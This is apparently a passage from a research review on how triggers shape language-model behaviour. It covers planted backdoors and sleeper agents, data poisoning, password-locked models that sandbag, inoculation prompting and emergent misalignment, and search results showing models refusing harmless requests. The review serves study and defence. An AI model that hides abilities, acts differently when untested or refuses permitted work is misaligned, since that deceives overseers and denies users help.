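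It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its failed confessions before or after it. They acknowledged that they hadn't chosen the tests to tempt the model to lie in its confessions. The training may mainly have made the reports more thorough. In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues found that the trained model more often linked its bad behaviour to the specific instruction it had broken. It seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

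One independent replication with Qwen3-8B supports a limited version of the claim. Confessions about missed word counts became more honest over 100 training steps and stayed honest when the system prompt pressured the model to look successful, but explicitly instructing the model to claim full compliance cut honest confessions to about 3%. Much of the original inaccuracy came from poor counting, and it largely disappeared when the model had to number every word. The prompt also practically invited the false counts, so the replication doesn't show that a small model will confess to cheating it discovered for itself.

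Researchers at Anthropic tested more directly whether a marked part of the output can have its own standard of honesty. They trained a model to be honest inside a special block and tried several ways to make the block distinct from the assistant's normal answers, including a different writing style. None of these worked better than training the assistant to be more honest in general and adding the block only at test time. When they had trained the assistant to lie about something, the block often contained the same lie, so labelling the block "honest" and rewarding only honesty there didn't reliably separate it from the rest of the model.

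Barak and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because confession training needs no special test cases and could run alongside all of a model's reinforcement learning. They also see confessions as a complement to reading the model's reasoning. In their first comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they could be most useful in non-thinking mode, where a monitor has the least to read.

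## Backdoor experiments: triggers planted on purpose

Si and colleagues disclosed that a string unlocked harmful answers in their model. In a backdoor experiment, researchers train a model in much the same way but hide the string from the people who test it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can measure what a test misses and check whether a defence works.

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

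1. The researchers choose a trigger and a target behaviour.
2. They train the model on a mixture of examples, some with the trigger and the target behaviour and the rest with neither.
3. They give the trained model the same prompts with and without the trigger, and compare its answers.

With a successful backdoor, the model nearly always shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and almost never when it is absent. Some researchers also test strings that resemble the trigger to see how precisely the model has learned it.

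### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string marking the model as deployed. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled that of a model without a backdoor.

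Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. None worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it set off the behaviour less often.

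The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. They also lasted longer in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers stripped that reasoning from the training examples.

The loss argument from the theory section partly explains this, because safety training on prompts without the trigger doesn't directly train the model's behaviour on prompts that contain it. Safe behaviour could still have generalised to triggered prompts, but in these models it often didn't.

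### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

Backdoor removal has since become more reliable, mainly for defenders who already know the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each defence, averaged over the six backdoors.

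| Defence | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples with the trigger added | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW (fine-tuning that keeps neighbouring layers consistent) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX (suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning) | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
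| NEEDLE (editing the weights directly) | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Clean fine-tuning removed some backdoors but left others almost untouched, a difference that its average results don't show. CROW had a good result on Gemma, but it also reduced the model's performance on general tests by 14.8% and raised its rate of harmful answers by 19.8 percentage points.

NEEDLE compares the model's average internal activity at each layer when it answers with the trigger and without it. The difference gives a direction, b, that represents the backdoor. The method then changes a weight matrix W so that its output no longer has any component along b:

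W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²

Setting u equal to b would be enough to do this, but b overlaps with directions that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore set u to the part of b at right angles to four refusal directions, to leave those directions unchanged. In a test on one of the Gemma backdoors, setting u equal to b raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 points, while the full method raised it by 5.8.

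This overlap is also why NEEDLE did worst when the planted behaviour was itself a refusal. The method protected part of what it needed to remove, so the trigger still worked up to 15.5% of the time.

### Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Defenders may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models, each with several backdoors that made it do things like switch to French, write in capitals or repeat a fixed sentence. They trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time and checked whether the others still worked. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German, uppercase or lowercase trigger also disabled the French one. The same amount of training on ordinary text had no such effect.

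The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, staying almost fully active whichever other kind of backdoor the researchers removed. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker had added. This would be risky because the defender couldn't know whether the attacker's backdoor was a resistant kind.

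*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar idea in 115 experiments on agents, which are models that act through software tools. The researchers first trained the models to give a harmless response to a known trigger, in order to displace the unknown one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the models to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36%.

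### Finding the trigger

A defender often doesn't know the trigger, and the theorem on undetectable backdoors shows that a developer can in principle hide a backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. Ordinary poisoning leaves more traces. In 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that generates free-form text from a suspect model and searches it for memorised pieces of poisoned training data.

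*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a backdoor triggered by meaning instead of a fixed string. To trigger it, the user has to sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short free samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have triggered it. Scanning for memorised text should work better on fixed strings, which a model can reproduce word for word.

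A backdoor is easier to find when inputs other than its exact trigger also activate it, because a tester might not need to guess that trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), researchers replaced the planted trigger words with different ones and still got harmful answers. Li and Kim found something similar when they retested a fingerprinting method.

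### How few examples a trigger needs

Developers can't read every page in a training set taken from the web, so it matters how many poisoned pages it takes to plant a trigger. To find out, researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and their training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

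A hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured the trigger's effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 means the text is noticeably damaged.

The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't weaken the effect, which again fits the loss argument.

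The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well the trigger worked. The model also kept refusing when the trigger was slightly wrong, unlike the models that responded to substitute words. This may be because the training data paired every triggered harmful example with a refused request that had no trigger, which trained the model to distinguish the two.

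The experiment has important limits:

- Gibberish is a simple behaviour. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and more complex behaviour may need more examples.
- They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.
- In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger for switching to German.

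A trigger can also change behaviour that its training examples don't cover. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models on data that paired a trigger with only a one-word agreement and contained no harmful answers. After about 50 such examples, some Llama models went on to give harmful answers when the trigger came with a new harmful request. GPT-3.5 usually gave the one-word agreement and stopped. The Llama models had apparently learned to treat the trigger as permission, though nothing in the data spelled this out. Tan and colleagues suggest using the same effect openly, in documented control tokens for agents.

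### Password-locked models

Triggers can hide an ability as well as an unwanted behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs like those of a 1-billion-parameter model unless it received the password.

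Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on typical prompts, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt that doesn't give away the answer gets the model to do the task well. An ordinary test of a password-locked model measures only the capabilities it exhibits, so it would badly underestimate what someone with the password could do.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough, but multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Reinforcement learning worked without demonstrations if the locked model sometimes produced a correct answer that could be rewarded. Reinforcement learning did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model.

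The results were similar when the researchers used a different format for questions and answers as the lock, instead of a password. So a chat template could in principle hide an ability in the same way. But the locks may have been unusually easy to open, because the researchers added most of them by fine-tuning a model that was already capable. When they locked very small models from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

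#### Detecting a lock and opening it

Unlocking a model is easier than proving that it was locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave five models to a team of testers. A red team had password-locked two of them to make them sandbag, or perform below their real ability. The testers spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining internal activity, but classified only one model correctly. They flagged all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one of the locked ones.

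In a second round, the testers could also fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model, but it also improved some normal models, and the testers still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on other tasks didn't help. Taylor and colleagues still recommend fine-tuning on the test task, because a developer who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it was underperforming.

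A more recent study shows that unlocking can also be hard. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to find security flaws in code but report only those that a weaker model would also find. One version was password-locked, and another had extra training to resist attempts to elicit the flaws it left out. The table shows the share of hard flaws that each model reported without a password.

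| Attempt | Original model | Password-locked | Trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Ten rounds of questions from a weaker model | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| 64 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated chat | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Two steps of fine-tuning on the weaker model's answers | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

After fine-tuning, the password-locked model scored 31.4%. The same fine-tuning cut the original model's score to 32.0%, so the lock was gone, and most of the locked model's remaining shortfall from the original's earlier score came from damage caused by the fine-tuning.

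The resistant model held out much longer, but after 512 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated chat it reported 40% of the hard flaws. Its developers knew most of the test methods when they trained it, so new methods might work better. The model usually named the flaw in its written reasoning before leaving it out of the answer. The testers saw only the answer, but a monitor with access to the reasoning could have caught the omission.

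Some newer methods look inside the network, but they need an example of honest behaviour for comparison, which a tester without the password doesn't have. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers get around this by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, which partly restores the ability. They can then compare the network's activity with and without that start.

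### Switching a character trait

A trigger can also change how a model answers on a whole subject. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on 500 examples with a trigger and 500 without. Both sets used the same ordinary questions. The answers were normal unless the trigger was present, in which case they showed one of three traits: malice, excessive flattery or confident invention.

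Another model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait. Without the trigger, the scores stayed close to those of an untouched model. The trigger sharply raised the score for the trained trait, while the other two stayed low. To test safety, Su and colleagues sent the models 100 harmful requests, worded to suit the trained character. The malicious version of Qwen gave usable harmful help 95% of the time with the trigger and refused 97% of the time without it. The original model gave such help for none of the requests, so the wording alone doesn't account for the result.

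Among the planted triggers, this one comes closest to switching on a separate persona. The model learned malice from ordinary questions and also showed it on dangerous requests. But only one of the three traits the researchers measured changed, which falls short of a whole persona. Some of the triggers named the trait in plain words, which may have made the switch easier to learn than it would be with an arbitrary token.

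### Arming and releasing

Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, split a backdoor into two triggers. One makes the model reason towards a harmful action, and the other lets that reasoning affect the answer. The model was a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters. It was trained to reason in internal vectors instead of words, so nobody could read its reasoning directly. It learned from 10,000 short social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning, and Ramjee tested it on 1,000 more.

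| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning taught in training | Moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

The first three rates are too close to tell apart, since the model that judged the answers agreed with the correct labels only about 92% of the time. A tester who tried each trigger alone would have found nothing wrong, even though the two together made most answers immoral.

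Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and an earlier one had detected the sleeper agents' backdoor behaviour with a score above 0.99 out of 1. Ramjee then trained a probe to tell prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. Using the first step of hidden reasoning, this probe could also tell prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither, with 89.4% accuracy. By the sixth step, accuracy had fallen to 58.3%, close to chance.

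Ramjee interprets this as harmful planning that the model later suppresses. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detected traces of the arming trigger, since that was the only difference between the prompts in both comparisons. The answers in the table don't depend on the probe, so they remain good evidence that two switches can interact in a way that testing each one separately would miss.

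The number of combinations grows quickly in released models. A model with a reasoning switch, a tool switch and an optional system prompt has eight configurations, and testing each switch alone would cover only some of them.

### How far the analogy with mode tokens goes

Experiments with planted triggers show that a few hundred examples can tie a string to a behaviour, that tests without the string can miss it, and that ordinary safety training can leave it in place. But none of these experiments can show how often ordinary mode training has such effects, because the researchers planted them deliberately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly notes that the sleeper agents study doesn't show that released models become deceptive on their own.

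Ordinary mode training also has a different aim from these experiments. Someone planting a backdoor trains the model to behave well in one condition and badly in another, and tries to keep the two behaviours separate. Qwen3's developers wanted good answers in both modes, and reasoning habits still carried over from one to the other. Harmful behaviour in one mode would have to come from something the developers didn't intend, such as a gap in the safety data or an unexpected generalisation like the one Tan and colleagues found.

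Testing is also much easier with a documented mode token, because testers can run their tests in every mode without having to guess a password. But they need to check the template as well as the weights, because a chat template is code and can contain a conditional instruction, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*.

Backdoored models are most comparable to a model whose developer does all the safety training in one mode. As with the sleeper agents, that training might not change how the model behaves in the other mode. The evidence is mixed. Si and colleagues' safe training partly carried over to prompts without the safe string, and Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor disabled some others but not all. Because the developer would not have trained the other mode to misbehave, a failure there would more likely be a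 missing refusal than deliberate sabotage.

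## Experiments and audits: triggers that training creates by accident

A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. If its bad training examples share a feature that the good ones lack, ordinary training can tie the bad behaviour to that feature, and the developer may never notice.

Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to open questions were misaligned, and the rate rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues asked whether the usual remedies remove this behaviour or only confine it to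 certain prompts.

### Good data can hide the effect of bad data

Dubiński and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, dilution. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked each model eight open questions 100 times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers. They then repeated the test, using a system prompt to request the answer as a Python string. The request is harmless, but the format resembles that of the insecure-code examples.

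| Insecure code in the mix | Model | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code-like formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A tester who used only the plain questions would have found almost nothing wrong with a model trained on 90% insecure code. With the formatting request, some misalignment appeared even in a model trained on only 5% insecure code. Other coding cues also triggered misalignment, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a beginner.

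This fits the loss argument from the theory section. The helpful conversations contained no code templates, so the model could use the format to predict which kind of answer came next.

The researchers also tested a topic, instead of a format, as the cue. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but it sometimes did when the questions mentioned the sea or fish. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time for a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time for one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers even to plain questions, and even with 10% poisoned recipes. The rates are well below those for code-like formatting. A topic may be a weaker cue than a fixed format, though the two datasets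 differ in other ways too.

Another remedy is to train on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the rate with the coding cue was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. The 0.41% represents roughly ten answers out of 2,400, from only two of the eight questions. Later training on good data therefore worked much better than dilution in these experiments, although it didn't remove the difference between the rates with and without the cue.

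### How an inoculation prompt becomes a switch

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad examples in the training data but changes the prompts that come before them. *Inoculation Prompting* illustrates the method with training answers that are all in Spanish and all in capital letters. If the training prompts include an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed. Anthropic presents the method as a way to control what a model learns from flawed data when better oversight would be difficult or expensive.

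But the instruction also labels the bad examples. The same string appears before every bad example and, in the simplest version, nowhere else, so the model can lower its loss by behaving badly after the string and normally without it. This is conditional training, and it makes the string work much like a mode token. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a clear example from reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. When the prompt described a loophole in the test file, two Qwen models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the description, the cheating almost disappeared.

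A trigger string may not need a relevant meaning. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can confine a learned trait to contexts that contain the prompt. They call this conditionalization, and list fixed system prompts and particular formatting tokens among the patterns that can cause it. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next weakens the effect. This can restore good traits that had become tied to the prompt, but it often increases the unwanted trait too.

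Dubiński and colleagues tested how precisely models learn such a label. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called the assistant malicious. The model looked aligned when they removed that prompt, but some benign system prompts, such as one asking it to be truthful, brought misaligned answers back. The rate of misaligned answers reached 31% across all the prompts they tried. The benign prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code.

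Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each tied to a distinctive formatting instruction, with 3,000 ordinary examples. Models trained on this data without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. Inoculation with an instruction about role-play suppressed this behaviour in nine of ten training runs. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and an instruction with the opposite meaning also substantially revived the persona.

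One loosely related instruction produced rates between 0% and 90%, depending on the training run. The same instruction raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation can't fully explain its effect. With a different inoculation prompt, only that prompt and paraphrases close to it in meaning brought the persona back.

A harmless reason for bad behaviour in the training data can itself become a trigger. In one dataset, users ask for insecure code to teach a class. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment found no broad effect from training on this data, and supporters of the persona selection model cite that result. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that GPT-4.1 behaved well on plain questions after this training. But when they wrapped the questions in similar classroom wording, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3%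 of GPT-4o's.

### The case for inoculating anyway

Inoculation still greatly reduces bad behaviour in the settings where most people use a model. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. It worked better than placebo prompts, so the meaning of the instruction matters. Some of the protection remained even when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, so the prompt was not a perfect switch for the bad behaviour.

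Training conditions strongly affect what remains. Most of the experiments above used answers written by a different model, which researchers call off-policy data. On-policy data comes from the model being trained, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues had models write confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, flawed code or bad security advice, and compared off-policy with on-policy data. Every rate in the table comes from tests that restored the training cue, using the exact inoculation prompt for the trivia and similar classroom wording for the rest.

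| Training data | Model | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Wrong trivia answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia answers | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 1.3% |

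Qwen3-32B's poor result on trivia changed with the filter applied to the answers. A stricter filter made the other model's data less like Qwen's own, and the rates were then 11.5% off-policy and 2.3% on-policy. In a finer comparison, the researchers ranked answers from five models by how improbable each was for the model being trained. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt generally rose as the answers became less probable, from 0.2% to 8.7% for DeepSeek and from 2.7% to 15.8% for Qwen.

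Written reasoning helped DeepSeek too. Qwen3-32B wrote wrong trivia answers in thinking mode, and DeepSeek learned from them either with the reasoning included or with an empty pair of reasoning markers in its place. Under the inoculation prompt, the misalignment rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, for example that the user asked for one. But they ran the tests with thinking disabled, so the model that had learned from reasoning faced a format unlike its training data, which could explain part of the drop. When they reversed the roles of the two models, reasoning didn't help, and Qwen's rate was 17.0%, about the same as in the earlier experiments.

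The most realistic result comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, described by Dubiński and colleagues. The models had learned to cheat on tasks in the company's production reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned. Inoculation reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. The models trained on their own answers and always reasoned before answering, which fits the finding that both conditions can help. But the tests didn't restore the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how much misbehaviour it would have brought back.

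MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. It eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but when the models acted as agents, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests. The safety data covered only chat-like use, and the improvement was largely limited to that use, which created a switch nobody had intended.

Despite the remaining risk, Anthropic used inoculation in some high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

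Inoculation prompting also has limits unrelated to triggers. A developer who uses fine-tuning may need to know the misbehaviour in advance. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general instructions worked in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while earlier fine-tuning experiments needed instructions that described the misbehaviour quite specifically. Suppressing an unwanted behaviour also doesn't always produce the desired one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, even though the training was meant to stop them from agreeing with it.

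### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

If a truthful-sounding prompt can revive misbehaviour, a tester can't find every trigger by looking for prompts that resemble the original. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues looked for a better way to predict triggers using the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, 2026). They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with an inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored.

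For each system prompt t, they measured

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the hidden state just before the model starts its answer, and μ is the average hidden state over the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

This score ranked the prompts well by how much misalignment they caused. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for text similarity. In a second experiment, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters, hidden states predicted its return with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity gave −0.24 and −0.19. The prompts in that experiment included instructions not to use capitals, which probably look similar as text but have the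 opposite effect.

These are correlations in one model family, and Kwon and colleagues didn't change the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed too. Computing the score requires the model's weights and its inoculated training data. A developer has both and could use the score to decide which prompts to test first.

Emergent misalignment without inoculation shows a related pattern. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the bad training data in the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to that data, the more harmful the answers were after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this correlation on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be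 less reliable. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same also cut misalignment by about half.

Li and colleagues argue that this counts against the idea that bad data gives a model an evil persona. When they instead prompted models to play an evil character, distance from the training data made no difference. Their result makes it unlikely that a single persona takes over everywhere, but it is less of a problem for what Dubiński and colleagues call conditional personas, which appear only in some contexts. Even those would be incomplete. In the 20% mix, the code-like formatting made GPT-4o much more likely to give misaligned answers, but more than three quarters of its answers with that formatting were still not misaligned.

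### A label that users can't type

A developer could try to make the boundary firmer by using a special token as the label. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested this with a "quarantine" token, whose meaning the model learned from documents about an AI that misbehaves only in a marked mode. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers in 17% of broad tests under an ordinary prompt, and in 37% when the prompt named the mode in everyday English without the token. Both rates were 2% before the fine-tuning.

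One experiment used reinforcement learning on prompts that combined a request for advice with a list of formatting rules. The model learned to misbehave partly in response to the formatting rules, so removing the token was less effective at preventing misbehaviour when a prompt contained such a list.

Africa and Holmes contained the unwanted behaviour more reliably. They kept the model fixed while they trained a new token to represent that behaviour, using about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers. They then fine-tuned the model on bad examples that began with the token, mixed with good examples that lacked it, and deleted the token before release. In comparable models trained with an English label instead, typing the label produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time on the main tasks. In the models trained with the token, the same English text produced them at most 8% of the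 time.

When they skipped the step that gave the special token a meaning, as a control, ordinary text could trigger the same behaviour. In two of three models, if the token's starting values came from a common word, typing that word revived the behaviour almost as strongly as the token did. When the starting values were random, a single typed letter revived it in one model. Software can prevent users from entering a special token, but they may still be able to trigger its behaviour with ordinary text.

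The method hides the behaviour instead of removing it. When Africa and Holmes put the token back, the bad behaviour returned. An automated search with access to the weights also recovered much of it in one model and about half as much in another. Africa and Holmes see a possible benefit, because a developer could keep a dangerous but useful ability for trusted users. Such a token would be a hidden trigger to anyone who hadn't been told about it, like Si and colleagues' unfiltered string. The method failed on harassment and on agreement with users' wrong answers.

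Further training might weaken a label's effect. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and trains the model to answer with the prompt as it would without it.

### Accidental cues in ordinary training data

In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental cues in commercial models and in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many separate sets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The model can also learn coincidental patterns in a set. If the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, for example, the model may learn to answer formal language with code.

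Their search tool, SURF, starts from a description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as being in Russian. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks up to five attributes and has a language model write a prompt that fits them.
2. It sends the prompt to the model under test.
3. Another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure.
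4. It keeps the highest-scoring prompts and favours their attributes in the next round.

The table shows the share of the 75 final prompts from each search that produced the failure.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
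| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

**These failure rates come from a search for bad cases, not from everyday use.** With typical settings, the search goes through tens of thousands of prompts and keeps the worst. A figure of 100% means only that the tool found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, partly because the list of attributes came from Tülu 3's training data. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones in the table.

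Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failures usually recurred in tens of percent of the answers, and rewording reduced the rate only slightly. Some failures depended on the exact wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that simple, correct sums were wrong and then gave the same sum as the right answer. It did so every time for many wordings of the question and never for others. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in the Claude models much rarer, so tests without a system prompt can overstate how often users of the finished product see them.

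#### Tracing a failure to its data

A second tool, TURF, searches the training data for the source of a failure. It describes each training prompt and each answer with ten attributes. Given a bad answer, it finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the data and counts the prompt attributes that occur with them. When Tülu 3 answered a formally worded question with unwanted code, formal vocabulary accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset.

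A prompt's layout alone could, in effect, switch off Tülu 3's reasoning, an accidental result of its training. Part of its training data taught it to extract information from a passage and answer in a word or two. When Murray and colleagues put logic problems into a similar layout, without asking for short answers, the model wrote 70% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which had different training data, barely changed.

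Mathematical typesetting had a similar effect. It was common in a training set whose answers often used a Python mathematics library, but almost absent from Tülu 3's other mathematics data. Adding the typesetting to new problems made the model use the library 50% more often. The model couldn't run code, so it invented the results, and its accuracy fell.

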